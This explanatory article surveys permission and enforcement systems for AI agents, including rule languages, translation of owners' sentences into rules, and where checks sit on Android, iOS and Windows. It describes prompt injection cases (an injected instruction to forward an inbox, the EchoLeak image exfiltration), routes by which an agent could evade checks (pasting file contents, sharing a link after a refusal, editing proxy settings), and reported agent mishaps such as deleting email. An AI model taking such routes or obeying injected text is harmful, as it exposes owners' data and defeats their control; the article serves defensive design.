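Joshi and colleagues object to relying on list order or priority numbers because neither records why one rule should override another. In their system, the person writing a policy states explicitly that a particular permission outranks a particular prohibition, and anyone reviewing the policy can see that statement. Most phone owners wouldn't write these statements themselves, but the software could get them by asking one more question, such as "You already allow transit tickets up to €5. Keep that exception?"

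### Prohibitions that nothing overrides

The most-specific method has a serious weakness when users create rules by answering prompts. Each "Always allow" adds a narrow permission, which overrides any broader prohibition. A tired owner could therefore undo an important prohibition one prompt at a time. An attacker who controls what the agent asks for could speed this up by making each request look reasonable.

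ConLeash handles some prohibitions separately for this reason. The user can state an invariant, a rule that must always hold, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". ConLeash blocks any call that breaks the invariant, even if other rules allow it, and doesn't offer a prompt that could weaken it.

Other systems do this by checking rules in layers. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that runs fixed safety checks before ordinary rules, so a broad permission cannot bypass them. According to Anthropic, a "deny" rule in Claude Code still applies in the mode that skips permission prompts and when a developer's own checking program has approved the call.

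Progent has a similar layer of general rules that apply to every task. A rule written for one task can't allow a call that the general layer forbids. If the general layer explicitly allows a call, Progent doesn't check the task's stricter rules. That behavior is less obviously desirable, and it means that broad permissions in the general layer need as much care as prohibitions.

An absolute prohibition is also more inconvenient when it's wrong, because the owner gets no prompt and has to find the rule and change it. "Never send my passwords to anyone" is a good candidate because it has few sensible exceptions, but the transit ticket shows why "Never spend money" is a poor candidate.

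### Following sensitive data from one step to the next

Two harmless permissions can combine into a harmful transfer. In Li and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry. The agent may search files and send email, both of which the job requires. It searches the home directory, finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive to someone outside. A check of only the last call would show an approved tool sending a new file with an unfamiliar name.

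ConLeash keeps a record of which files and locations hold sensitive data. Security researchers call this taint tracking. The record starts with the places the user has marked as sensitive, and ConLeash updates it after each call that runs:

- If a call reads or writes data, the destination takes on the data's label in addition to any label it already had.
- If a call executes a command or starts a program, ConLeash marks the output as sensitive whatever went in, because it can't tell what the program did.
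- If a call deletes something, ConLeash removes that item from the record.

In the example, the archive becomes sensitive because it contains a sensitive file. The email is then ⟨anywhere on the computer, external network, sensitive, {write}⟩, which matches rule 3 in the earlier table. If the user has made that rule an invariant, ConLeash blocks the email, even though the user has approved both tools.

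The published definitions leave a way around rule 3. The agent could read the file into its context and then write the contents into the body of an email. The data would come from the agent's context, which ConLeash doesn't treat as part of the computer, so rule 3 wouldn't cover the call. The data would still carry the sensitive label, so a permission to send non-sensitive text wouldn't cover it either, and ConLeash would prompt the user instead of blocking the call. A second prohibition with the agent's context as its source would close the gap.

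Sensitive labels that spread easily are safe, but they could make that second rule block ordinary work. The three update steps never remove a sensitive label except by deletion. Taken literally, they mean that once an agent has read one sensitive file, its whole context stays sensitive, and the rule would then block every later message to the outside.

Michael and Roesner found that systems using security labels often let users label their own requests but not outside data or tools. ConLeash goes further by letting users mark sensitive locations, but this helps only if they know where their sensitive files are.

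### Rules about tools and rules about resources

Progent and AC4A avoid ConLeash's general labels. A Progent rule names one tool and sets conditions on the values in the call. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. This makes the transit limit easy to write, as long as calls to the ticket tool include the seller and the price. Progent applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one. Each rule also specifies whether to stop the agent, consult the user or return an error message when it blocks a call; Progent has no separate "ask" decision.

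In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so a language model proposes rules for reading email and using Slack. Once the agent has looked up Alice's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow messages only to her. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent then posts the summary.

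Letting a language model rewrite the rules during a task seems risky, because the same injected instruction could reach that model. Progent compares the old and new rules using a solver, a program that decides logical questions. New rules take effect automatically only if they allow no call that the old rules blocked. Other updates need approval, but in one set of tests these were only 6% of the total. Progent also lets the owner make approval automatic, which weakens the protection.

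Because each rule belongs to one tool, an owner whose agent has three tools that can send email needs the same recipient limit three times. Sharma and Grossman designed AC4A to avoid this by attaching permissions to the resource. A permission combines a place in a hierarchy with an action:

```
Year(2026)::Month(June), read
```

Each app supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the owner has granted, and the call runs only if none are left. In a flight-booking demonstration, the permission above let the agent check the calendar for June but not July. It also did not let the agent add an event on 29 June, which requires "create". Booking a particular flight and reading the credit card each needed a separate permission.

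The same permissions apply when an agent uses a website. AC4A covers the forbidden parts of the page with dark boxes before the agent sees them. Someone has to link parts of the page to permissions, for example by recording that the calendar's "Save" button writes to the chosen date, because the label "click" alone doesn't show what a click does.

Sharma and Grossman consider these mappings AC4A's biggest practical limitation, because they are hard to write and they break when a site changes. AC4A also relies on the mappings being correct. If a calendar's function returns only January for a call that also reads part of February, AC4A won't detect the error. Michael and Roesner do not count AC4A's enforcement as deterministic, because the functions that apps supply could use AI.

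Under the hierarchy, permission for a month includes every day in it, so an owner can't grant access to June but keep one day private. In AC4A, "write" permission usually includes deletion, so allowing the agent to correct one event could also let it delete another on the same date.

| | ConLeash | Progent | AC4A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule describes | Where data moves and with what effects | One tool and the values in the call | A resource and an action |
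| What connects a call to a rule | Labels from a language model | The tool's name and values | A function or page mapping |
| When nothing covers a call | Ask | Block | Refuse, except for unmapped parts of web pages |
| Transit tickets up to €5 | No part for price | Possible if the call states seller and price | Only as a separate resource |

The last row is based on an example from Sharma and Grossman. To allow purchases under $200, an app would have to define "checkout under 200 USD" as a resource separate from "checkout". They plan to add comparisons later.

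### What these languages cannot express

The most obvious omission is time limits. ConLeash can't express "allow for today", and AC4A permissions last until someone removes them. Time limits aren't hard to enforce with ordinary code, though. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* counts how often the agent has used each tool in a fixed period and blocks further calls once the count passes a limit. A limit on total spending needs a similar running record.

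ConLeash's language also doesn't distinguish internal from external email domains, so it missed violations when Li and colleagues tested the rule "never add external attendees to calendar events". A participant in their user study did succeed with a rule of the form "only send emails to @acme.com addresses", probably because it names a pattern the program can look for, while the first rule depends on which company the user works for. Users could enter their company's domain once and have the interface fill it in, although contractors with company addresses would still count as insiders.

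Some limits depend on information the agent finds during the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can write the correct recipient and amount into a rule beforehand, because the agent has to look them up. A list of permitted tools would allow a payment of any size to anyone. Sapien's language can instead require the agent to read the transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount found in them. Progent can restrict the payment only after a language model has read the transactions and rewritten the rule.

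An owner may also want to attach a duty to a permission, as in "you can book it, but tell me afterwards". A language limited to allow, ask and never cannot express the second half. Joshi and colleagues include such duties in their language, with a deadline and a warning to someone if the agent misses it. The duty begins only after the action, so it suits a restaurant booking better than an irreversible payment.

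Other conditions depend on meaning. Code can check that an email goes to the right person, but not that it faithfully summarises a document. Tiffany and colleagues let a rule send a language model a yes-or-no question about specific values. The model receives much less input than the agent does, which should make it harder to mislead, but two identical calls could still get different answers.

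## Translating a user's own sentences into rules

Some limits that matter to owners don't fit any fixed question. "Never send my tax form to anyone" is about one document, and "only email people at work" is about one group of recipients. A single answer for all sending would block ordinary replies, let the agent send the tax form, or make it ask the owner about every message.

An interface can collect a more precise wish in two other ways, by offering a sentence with blanks or by letting the owner type freely:

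| Method | "Only email people at work" | What it can express | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Choose an answer for all sending | Choices the designer foresaw | The nearest answer is too broad or too strict |
| Sentence with blanks | "The assistant may email only [work contacts]" | New values in sentences the designer wrote | The list behind the blank is wrong or out of date |
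| Free text | Type the sentence | Anything the owner can put into words | The software builds a different rule and nobody notices |

The first two methods need no translation, because each choice already corresponds to a condition that code can check. Owners can also see what the rules leave out. If they can't find the tax form in the menu, they know that no rule protects it. With free text, the software accepts the sentence, and the owner learns what the rule doesn't cover only when it fails.

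People also type things that aren't rules. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected privacy statements from 307 smartphone users. A statement can contain a usable rule, such as sharing location only for navigation, or just a general concern about privacy. Their system gives the whole statement to a model that decides each request, without first turning the statement into a fixed rule.

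### Two earlier attempts

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium adopted as a web standard in 2002, used a fixed vocabulary. A website published a machine-readable privacy policy, and the user's browser compared it with the user's preferences. A companion language, APPEL, expressed those preferences as rules. Few people would write APPEL by hand, so programs such as AT&T's Privacy Bird offered a menu of settings instead.

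P3P failed mainly because websites published inaccurate policy codes. Internet Explorer blocked some cookies from sites without an acceptable policy, so sites had a reason to publish whatever codes got their cookies accepted. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in the short policy codes of about a third of some 33,000 sites. The World Wide Web Consortium declared the standard obsolete in 2018. Agent rules are open to the same inaccuracy when they rely on a tool developer's own description of the tool.

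In SPARCLE, an IBM research project of the mid-2000s, an employee typed a company privacy rule in ordinary English. Hand-built grammars then picked out who could use which data, for what purpose and under what condition. The employee could correct these parts before the software produced a machine-readable version. In an IBM experiment, 36 people new to policy writing wrote better rules with a short guide or a structured list than with free text alone.

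SPARCLE never became a widely used product, probably in part because a company still had to connect phrases such as "customer records" to its databases, a step the project had left for later. Language models have largely replaced the grammars, but someone still has to work out which files and contacts a phrase refers to.

### Drafting a rule and testing it

ConLeash lets owners type the prohibitions that no other rule can override. Li and colleagues call their translation method "propose-then-verify":

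1. One call to a language model receives the owner's sentence, the descriptions of the available tools and a list of conditions that the rule engine can check. The model drafts a rule.
2. A separate call receives the sentence and the tool descriptions, and the model writes test cases. Each is a specific tool call with an expected result. Some should trigger the prohibition and others should not.
3. The rule engine, which is ordinary software, runs the draft on the tests. It also rejects drafts that are badly formed.
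4. If a result differs from the expected one, the software sends the failure back to the model for another draft.

For the tax form, a draft might look like this in pseudocode (a W-2 is the American form that reports a year's wages):

```
rule "tax form"
    when  the call sends an email
    and   an attachment's name contains "w2"
    then  NEVER
```

One test might email `w2.pdf` to a friend, which the rule should block, and another might email a holiday picture, which the rule should allow. A first draft that blocked every attachment would fail the second test.

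Li and colleagues tried the method with 16 people, who each typed one rule for each of three tasks and then worked with a live agent. In the first task, the agent summarised a project's files but had to stay away from a tax document. In the second, it tidied study notes but had to leave a journal and an unfinished blog post alone. In the third, it looked for a birthday present but could not check out without permission. ConLeash compiled and enforced 45 of the 48 rules. The three failures came from two participants whose wording was too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". "Touch" could mean open, edit, delete or send, and "my photos" could mean one folder or every image on the computer. Asking the participant what they meant might have made the rule enforceable, but the method has no such step.

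The result is encouraging, but the trial was fairly easy because the researchers had already decided what needed protecting, and the files had names and locations that a rule could match. ConLeash did less well on a larger benchmark, where a language model had proposed the prohibitions. In test sessions that contained a violation, it made every decision correctly 86.4% of the time with one MCP server and 73.9% of the time with several.

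The shopping task also shows that a rule can count as enforced without quite matching the request. "Never check out without my permission" requires a permission prompt, but ConLeash's prohibitions can only block actions. The nearest available rule is presumably "never check out", which would also block purchases the owner wanted to approve.

Because these rules can only block, a bad translation gives the agent no new access. It can still do harm by failing to block what the owner meant it to block, since an owner who believes the tax form is safe may pay less attention to later prompts about attachments.

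### How accurate the translations are

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested machine-written rules in three settings, including household robots. They wrote ten safety guidelines, such as not putting objects on a stove if they cannot be heated. OpenAI's o1, now several generations old, turned the guidelines into rules and wrote the code to check their conditions. The reported recall, normally the share of unsafe cases that the rules catch, was 70.96%. The reported precision, normally the share of blocked cases that were unsafe, was 95.56%.

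These figures call for caution, because the same paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would be the recall under the usual definitions. Wang and colleagues, a separate team that surveyed 21 agent systems, interpret 70.96% as meaning that the model missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. But AgentSpec's test counted scenarios, not constraints, and one faulty rule can miss many scenarios.

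The individual mistakes are more useful than the percentages. A guideline against pouring liquids when the result would be unsafe became a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. In the tests on computer code, some rules protected only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. A personal assistant could easily make the same mistake by protecting `w2.pdf` but not the owner's other tax documents.

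More recent systems leave the model less to write. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) have the model fill in a fixed form stating who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under what condition. Ordinary code then builds the rule. They tested this on 714 sentences from the requirements documents of health-record, course-registration and conference systems. Marking the results themselves, without knowing which system had produced each one, they judged that 95.7% of the translations preserved the sentence's meaning. Only 44.5% exactly matched a human annotator's version, partly because one sentence can correctly become several different rules.

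A correctly translated rule can still lose a condition when it is exported to the software that enforces it. The engine that Habib and colleagues used cannot check conditions such as "after registration closes", so in their basic export, 98 of 715 permissions gave more access than the written policy did. They recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions, so the engine refuses those requests unless the application checks the condition itself.

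*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Its system correctly translated 50.3% of 372 written access statements, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Most of the system's failures were refusals. It rejected 166 statements as lacking a clear subject, action or resource. On the 77 statements that both methods attempted, the system got 90.9% right and the single prompt 74.0%. A refusal is fairly safe if the owner hears about it. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy warn about errors that are harder to notice, such as a rule for "the assigned nurse" that admits every nurse, or one that omits "for their team".

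"Only email people at work" is harder to translate because its meaning depends on who typed it. Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, tested models on 450 requests from simulated office workers, such as a request for access to "our GitLab" when the organisation might have several GitLab servers. The best models reached 96.9% accuracy in small networks, but some fell below 20% in large ones. Selecting the relevant part of the network beforehand raised the best result to 98.7%. A phone assistant could likewise narrow the address book to likely colleagues before drafting a rule.

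### When the rule and the tests share a mistake

Propose-then-verify catches a draft rule that fails its tests, but not a misreading that the draft and the tests share. Suppose an owner at a company called Acme types "only email people at work", and the draft allows only addresses ending in `@acme.com`. The tests check that the agent can email a colleague at Acme but not a friend with a private address. Both tests pass, but the rule blocks the owner's closest colleague, a contractor whose address has a different ending. Similarly, if every test of the tax-form rule attaches `w2.pdf`, none will reveal that the agent can paste the figures into the message.

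Generating the rule and the tests in separate calls offers limited protection against misreading, because both calls start from the same sentence. Li and colleagues also name only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, for the whole process. They don't report how often the rule and the tests reflected the same misreading.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's tests are even less independent. Their system builds the rule and the tests from the same extracted parts. If the rule would allow a test request that should be refused, the system changes the request until the rule refuses it. This repairs badly built tests, but it could also hide a rule that is too broad. Two extra checks compare the rule with the original text, but they look only for dropped ownership conditions, such as "their own", and dropped status conditions, such as "pending". The researchers list more independent tests as future work.

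In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use different models for the two jobs. Their system works out a software application's access policy from its code and documentation. They warn that the models may still make the same errors because both read the same evidence, so they reviewed 390 of the tests by hand and found 91.5–96.9% correct, depending on the group. In a method like ConLeash's, an incorrect test would send a correct draft back for changes.

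Habib and colleagues tested whether a second model helps catch faulty translations. They had a model compare each finished rule with its source sentence, alongside some simple code checks. When the model that had done the translation also did the comparing, this process found 26 of the 31 faulty sentences. A model from another family found 24, and the two together found 27, only one more than the first model. Wessner and colleagues are more hopeful about a second model because their best models tended to fail on different requests. Still, neither model could account for the contractor unless the owner or the owner's data supplied that fact.

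### Letting the owner check the translation

The software could show the owner the rule restated in plain words. It should generate the restatement from the compiled rule, because a model asked to restate the owner's sentence might do so correctly even when the compiled rule is wrong. Habib and colleagues do this with fixed templates. For the tax form, a template might produce "The assistant may never email an attachment whose name contains 'w2'", and the owner might then notice that the rule doesn't cover pasted text.

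Habib and colleagues tested restatements by having a model read them. The model found 94.6% of 650 errors planted in rules, including every swap of a permission and a prohibition. On the system's real output, the full check sent 10.5% of sentences to a person for review. Much of its success there came from the code checks, which look for words such as "may" or "must" in sentences that produced no permission or duty. A restatement can't reveal that mistake, because there is no rule to restate. Three of the five errors the check missed were lost conditions in rules that otherwise stayed close to the original wording. People might well overlook those too, but the study didn't test whether ordinary owners notice a wrong restatement.

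Showing users examples of what a rule will allow and block could make its consequences easier to see. ConLeash already generates test cases that could serve as examples, but Li and colleagues describe no step that shows users the tests or the compiled rule. If a user's rule forbids sending tax forms to "anyone", a useful example would be "Block: email `w2.pdf` to your accountant". Many people who type "anyone" don't mean their accountant, and they could correct the rule with one tap. The software could find such examples by drafting two plausible rules and looking for a call that one allows and the other blocks. Yan proposes similar previews, but neither study measured whether examples help users catch a bad translation.

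The third check is a trial run, in which software applies the new rule to a record of the agent's past actions. An owner might learn that the work-only email rule would have stopped 14 messages last month, three of them to the contractor. *NOMOS* tested an automated version on simulated customer-service work. During development, the trial run found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in sessions where the agent had completed its task correctly. The system raises an alarm when a rule would refuse at least 90% of such calls, and no rule in the two sets used for the final evaluation reached that level.

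*NOMOS* also compares each drafted rule with the tools' input formats before any trial run. This check repaired or rejected 37% of the drafts for an airline's policy and 13% for a retailer's. One draft required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else, which blocked the lookups needed for authentication. Neither check needs a language model, so both could run on every rule an owner types.

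Past actions are more useful for finding rules that block too much than rules that block too little. If the agent has never tried to send the tax form, a sound rule and a useless one will both have blocked no messages. A new owner has no history, so the software would have to use invented examples until the agent had done some work.

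## Placing the check where every action must pass

A correct rule against emailing a tax form does nothing if the agent can send the form by a path where no program consults the rule. Engineers call the place where software stops an action and checks it, before it takes effect, an enforcement point. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out three conditions for such a check, and security engineers still use them:

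- It runs every time, so no action can take effect without passing it.
- The program it governs cannot change it or switch it off.
- It is small enough for people to examine and test thoroughly.

The "hard rule" that OpenClaw wrote into its memory file after deleting Summer Yue's email fails the first two conditions, because the model can ignore or rewrite the rule.

Android already applies the second condition to ordinary apps. Each app runs in its own process, which other apps cannot interfere with. According to a document in Android's source code (copied by AICP, a modified version of Android), no app's code can be trusted, so the side that receives a request has to check the permission. By the same reasoning, a check inside the agent's own software is weaker than one in the program that receives the agent's request.

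### Five places for a check

The $35 airport ride looks different depending on where the check sits:

| Where the check sits | What it sees when the agent books the ride | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The ride app using the network and the phone's location | The price, and the fact that this is a purchase |
| Functions an app offers to agents | A function name such as "book ride", with a time and an address | The same booking made by tapping the app's buttons |
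| Proxy between agent and tools | A tool call with its name and values | Typed commands, taps, and tools connected some other way |
| Control of the screen | The app's name, a picture and the position of a tap | What the tap will do |
| Browser run in the cloud | Web pages, form entries and requests to websites | Anything done outside that browser |

The operating system comes closest to checking every action, because a program cannot open a file or use the microphone without it. The agent also has little chance of altering it. But a modern operating system is far too large for anyone to examine completely, and it identifies actions by the resources they use. A reply about dinner and a tax form leave the phone as similar streams of encrypted data. It is therefore easy to enforce "never read this folder" at this level but hard to enforce "ask before spending."

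A proxy like Yan's receives each tool call in full, and the code that decides whether to allow it can be short enough to check by hand, although the language model that labels the tools can't be checked that way. The proxy fails the first condition if the agent can type system commands or connect to a server directly, because the agent can then bypass it. An agent that runs with the owner's full rights on a computer may also be able to edit the settings file that routes its tools through the proxy, which would break the second condition.

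A cloud browser runs on a company's servers, and the agent works there. The company can inspect everything the browser sends, and the agent can't reach files on the owner's phone unless someone uploads them. However, once the owner signs in to an email account, the agent can do whatever that account allows, and the phone's permissions no longer apply. The owner also has to trust a check that runs on the company's servers.

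### Named functions on Android

Android's AppFunctions let an app offer named operations to agents, much as an MCP server offers tools. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes the sequence, which works on devices with Android 16 or later:

1. A developer declares a function, such as one that creates a calendar event from a title and a start time.
2. A software library turns the declarations into a list, which Android indexes.
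3. An agent searches the index and reads the descriptions of functions it might need.
4. The agent chooses a function and supplies the values. Android passes the call to the app, which carries it out.

An agent's calls to an app pass through Android, which can refuse them before anything happens. The documented check is on who is calling. To find or call another app's functions, an agent needs the `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` permission, which Google states Android grants only to authorised system assistants. Installing another company's assistant and approving its requests is not enough. An app can call its own functions without the permission. Developers who want Gemini, Google's assistant, to use their functions must also join a preview programme, and until they publish there, only their listed testers can try the functions.

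This permission controls which assistants may call functions, but not which actions the owner wants. An assistant with it could both create a note and send a message. Android could apply the owner's standing rules at the same point, because it has the function's name and values. Labels might be easier to get here than for MCP tools. Google's reference page for *android.app.appfunctions* includes predefined schemas, which are shared descriptions of well-known functions. If a schema for sending messages carried the label "sending", every app that used it would get the same label without a model guessing.

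Starting with the Android release code-named Cinnamon Bun, the system withholds the calling agent's name from apps, and Google strongly recommends that functions behave the same way for every caller. An app can disable a function for all agents, but not for a particular one. Android or the agent's own software therefore has to enforce any rule that applies only to a particular agent.

Some calls also never reach Android's check. Google expects agents to consider AppFunctions alongside MCP tools on remote servers. An agent could add a birthday party to the owner's calendar through a function on the phone or through a tool in the cloud, and a rule enforced only on the phone wouldn't apply to the cloud tool.

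### The counterparts from Apple and Microsoft

Apple's nearest equivalent is App Intents, a framework in which developers declare actions that Siri and the Shortcuts app can run. Apple has a separate control for reading what an app displays. It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* reports that iOS 27.2 added an "Excluded Apps" list, and that Siri AI, Apple's current assistant, can't read any app on it. The owner chooses the apps and the operating system enforces the list, which is sound for a rule about a whole app. But the list doesn't distinguish between reading a message and sending one, and it applies only to Siri, so an owner who also uses another company's agent needs a different control for that agent.

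Microsoft's 2025 preview for Windows gives each agent its own account, separate from the owner's, so Windows can apply its ordinary file permissions to the agent. Microsoft also announced in May 2025 that Windows would route MCP traffic through a proxy belonging to the operating system. This proxy would see individual calls from a position that an agent can't easily change. It would still miss actions an agent takes by operating the screen.

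### A tap has no label

*The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) presents screen control as a way for agents to use apps that have no dedicated functions, without any work from the apps' developers. It acknowledges that AppFunctions give apps more control. According to Siddiqui (2026) in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Gemini opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops just before checkout so the owner can confirm.

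A call to a named function might read "book ride, 6:00 AM, airport", but the same step on a screen is only a tap at a certain position. The button's text helps only sometimes, because "Continue" can open another page or charge a card. If the ride app ticks the box for unwanted $12 insurance in advance, the agent buys the insurance without a separate tap, by leaving the box alone. A check that examines taps can't detect the purchase until the final tap, which charges $47 with the insurance included.

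So a program has to interpret the page. McCullough writes that Gemini is "designed to alert users" before sensitive tasks such as purchases. This is useful, but how firmly it limits the agent depends on what recognises the purchase. If the model that taps the screen also decides which pages count as checkouts, the check fails Anderson's second condition, and misleading text on the page could corrupt both the model's actions and the check. A separate program could instead recognise the page from a prepared map, as AC4A does for websites, but this would work only until someone redesigned the app.

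Android can be much firmer about which apps an agent operates. An agent can run automated tasks only in apps that are on Google's list and have a matching signing certificate, which is cryptographic evidence of who published the app. An impostor using a familiar name would therefore fail the check. Siddiqui found 134 apps on the list, 20 of them only in a test version of Android. But Google decides which apps to include, and the list covers whole apps rather than individual actions. In India, Gemini can operate the delivery app Zomato but not its rival Swiggy, and Zomato's listing does not distinguish between browsing a menu and paying for dinner.

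Owners may be getting more control over agents. In a test version of Android, 9to5Google found a setting called "Screen automation" that lets apps complete tasks by interacting with other apps' screens. It appeared only on Pixel 10 phones. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) describes code that would let an agent operate apps the owner has allowed, even while the phone is locked, though Google may never release the feature. A list of allowed apps would be better than a single switch, but the owner probably isn't watching the agent while the phone is locked.

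Google's other safeguard is to let owners monitor the agent. According to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*, owners can watch Gemini's progress live, and a notification they cannot dismiss shows when it is working. Google also plans a record of which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) describes a related settings page that will list the agents on a phone. An owner can take over from Gemini at any time, but a payment may go through before they react. A record that names only the app also won't show whether the agent read a menu or ordered from it.

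### Signal and Muse

Signal, a messaging app run by a nonprofit, encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. The digital-rights group EFF notes that Signal offers no integration with Gemini for writing and sending messages. An app can therefore decline to offer an agent this kind of integration. But it still has to display messages in readable form, and Klosowski (2026) points out in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that Google and Apple have both released features in the past year that can read what apps display.

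In November 2026, Reuters reported that Muse, Meta's AI agent, could read Signal messages on a Mac and an Android phone. Reuters ran the tests with Signal employees and the AI Now Institute, and an iPhone blocked the same requests, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. Muse relied on broad permissions that the user had granted during setup rather than on Connector, its official tool for linking to other services, as The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) explains. Meta replied that agents have to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant.

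Signal's restrictions, announced on 20 November, mainly concern the assistants built into phones. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026), president of the Signal Foundation, writes that these assistants capture messages and make them available to a local database or a remote server that Signal doesn't control. She calls this "an existential threat to Signal".

Signal's protection differs by system. On iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots of its own screens by default, and owners can turn this off or pause it for ten minutes. On Android, it turns on a similar setting when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* explains that on many manufacturers' versions of Android, Signal can't reliably detect a screenshot attempt once screenshots are off, and that blocking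 all screenshots would have made the app worse to use. TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* reports that Signal can't reliably block screenshots on a Mac, so Signal advises people to add the app to Siri's list of excluded apps. Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete because an agent might also find messages in files stored on the device.

Meta's reply and Signal's complaint can both be accurate. The user did grant access, although the other people in the chat did not. But the user granted it through a screen permission, and what that exposed depended on which apps were on the screen. Someone who had never linked Signal through Connector could reasonably believe that Muse couldn't access it.

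The case also shows why Anderson's first condition matters so much. Signal's code is open to inspection, and Whittaker describes its encryption protocol as formally verified, meaning that mathematical proofs support its security. Few consumer products come closer to meeting the third condition. An assistant can still read a message on the screen, because the app has already decrypted it.

#### What Signal asks for

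Whittaker asks Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers an easy, documented way to opt an app out of AI access without making the app worse to use. The opt-out would cover the screen, stored files, notifications and other system features. She also asks the companies to better document how their agents work and what data they process. She sees a growing need for tools to guard against agents from other companies, such as Muse, that use settings designed for people with disabilities.

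The second request is easier to defend, because nobody can verify a check without knowing what it does. Whittaker writes that Signal's developers have spent months investigating how AI systems access application data on Android and iOS. Google says that key parts of its AI security architecture are open to audit, which would help with the second request but wouldn't give developers the opt-out.

The three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment for *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'* (Starks, 2026). Whittaker is cautiously optimistic about talks with Google and Apple. In the week of her post, Apple closed the route that Muse had used on the Mac. The Korea Times reports that the same update added new permissions that allow agents similar access with more warnings. This is closer to Meta's view that the user should decide.

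#### The case against letting apps refuse

An app's refusal can override a choice that belongs to the owner. For example, an owner who has already answered "allow" to reading messages might want an assistant to find a restaurant's address in a long chat, but the messaging app could still refuse.

When Signal blocked screenshots on Windows in 2025, it used a feature designed to protect copyrighted films and similar material. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from screenshotting conversations* (2025) reports Signal's warning that this might interfere with accessibility software for people with impaired vision. An AI agent that reads a screen aloud and taps on request may itself be accessibility software, so people with disabilities could lose access they rely on if it is blocked. To avoid this, operating systems need to distinguish assistive use from other use, and the Muse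 case suggests that they do this poorly.

Developers could also refuse for reasons unrelated to privacy. A shop might exclude assistants that compare its prices with a competitor's, and a company with its own assistant might block all others. If any app could opt out for any reason, each developer could veto what owners automate.

Signal's settings suggest a reasonable compromise, in which the app refuses by default and the owner can overrule it. This leaves the other participants exposed, because one person who switches the protection off can reveal everyone's messages. A participant could always copy messages by hand, but an assistant can collect whole conversations without anyone deciding to share a particular message. That is a good reason for a messaging app to refuse assistants by default, but a much weaker reason to let a shop block an assistant from reading its prices.

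### Four kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is an action that no rule addresses, or one that reaches its effect without passing an enforcement point. Each kind leaves a different trace, provided that the check keeps a log of the calls it sees and the rule that decided each one:

| Gap | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | The agent moves a calendar event, which belongs to no category | The log shows a call that only the default decided |
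| No check on the route | The agent reads a chat from the screen | Something has happened that has no entry in the log |
| Effect outside the device | A free trial starts billing after a month | The log shows an approved call, but an outside record shows a larger or later effect |
| Another route after a refusal | The agent can't email a file, so it uploads the file and shares a link | A refusal, then a different action with the same file, recipient or amount |

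Missing rules are the easiest to find and fix. Software can count the calls that matched no rule and were handled by the default, then prompt the owner about the most frequent kind.

An unchecked route is harder to detect because actions that use it don't appear in the log. Finding one requires comparing the log with another record, such as the Sent folder or a bank statement. Reading leaves much less evidence than sending or paying, and a Signal conversation looks the same after an agent has read it. Deliberate testing may be the only way to find an unchecked route for reading. Reuters and Signal used such testing to establish what Muse could do.

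An agent can leak data without doing anything that looks like sending it. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant leak data through an image that the software loaded automatically, without the user clicking anything or seeing anything on the screen. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. A rule on the "send email" tool would not have stopped the leak, but a check on all outgoing connections might have.

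Effects outside the device can surprise an owner even when the check worked as designed. UA.News reports that one Meta tester said Muse had mistakenly signed up his dog for an insurance plan at $888 a month, up from his previous rate of $200. As with a free trial, a check on the phone could stop only the sign-up. A spending limit on the card would catch the later charges, because each one has to go through the card issuer. The issuer, which is outside both the agent and the phone, may therefore be one of the best places to enforce limits on spending.

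The last gap can begin with an error message that tells the agent to try other tools or values, as Progent's does. This helps if the owner objected to a $35 ride and would accept a $20 one, but not if the owner didn't want a ride at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting an entire approach. A prompt could offer both answers, "not this one" and "don't do this any other way". For the second, the software would have to record the refused outcome and what it involves, such as sending this file to this person, and apply the refusal to every tool.

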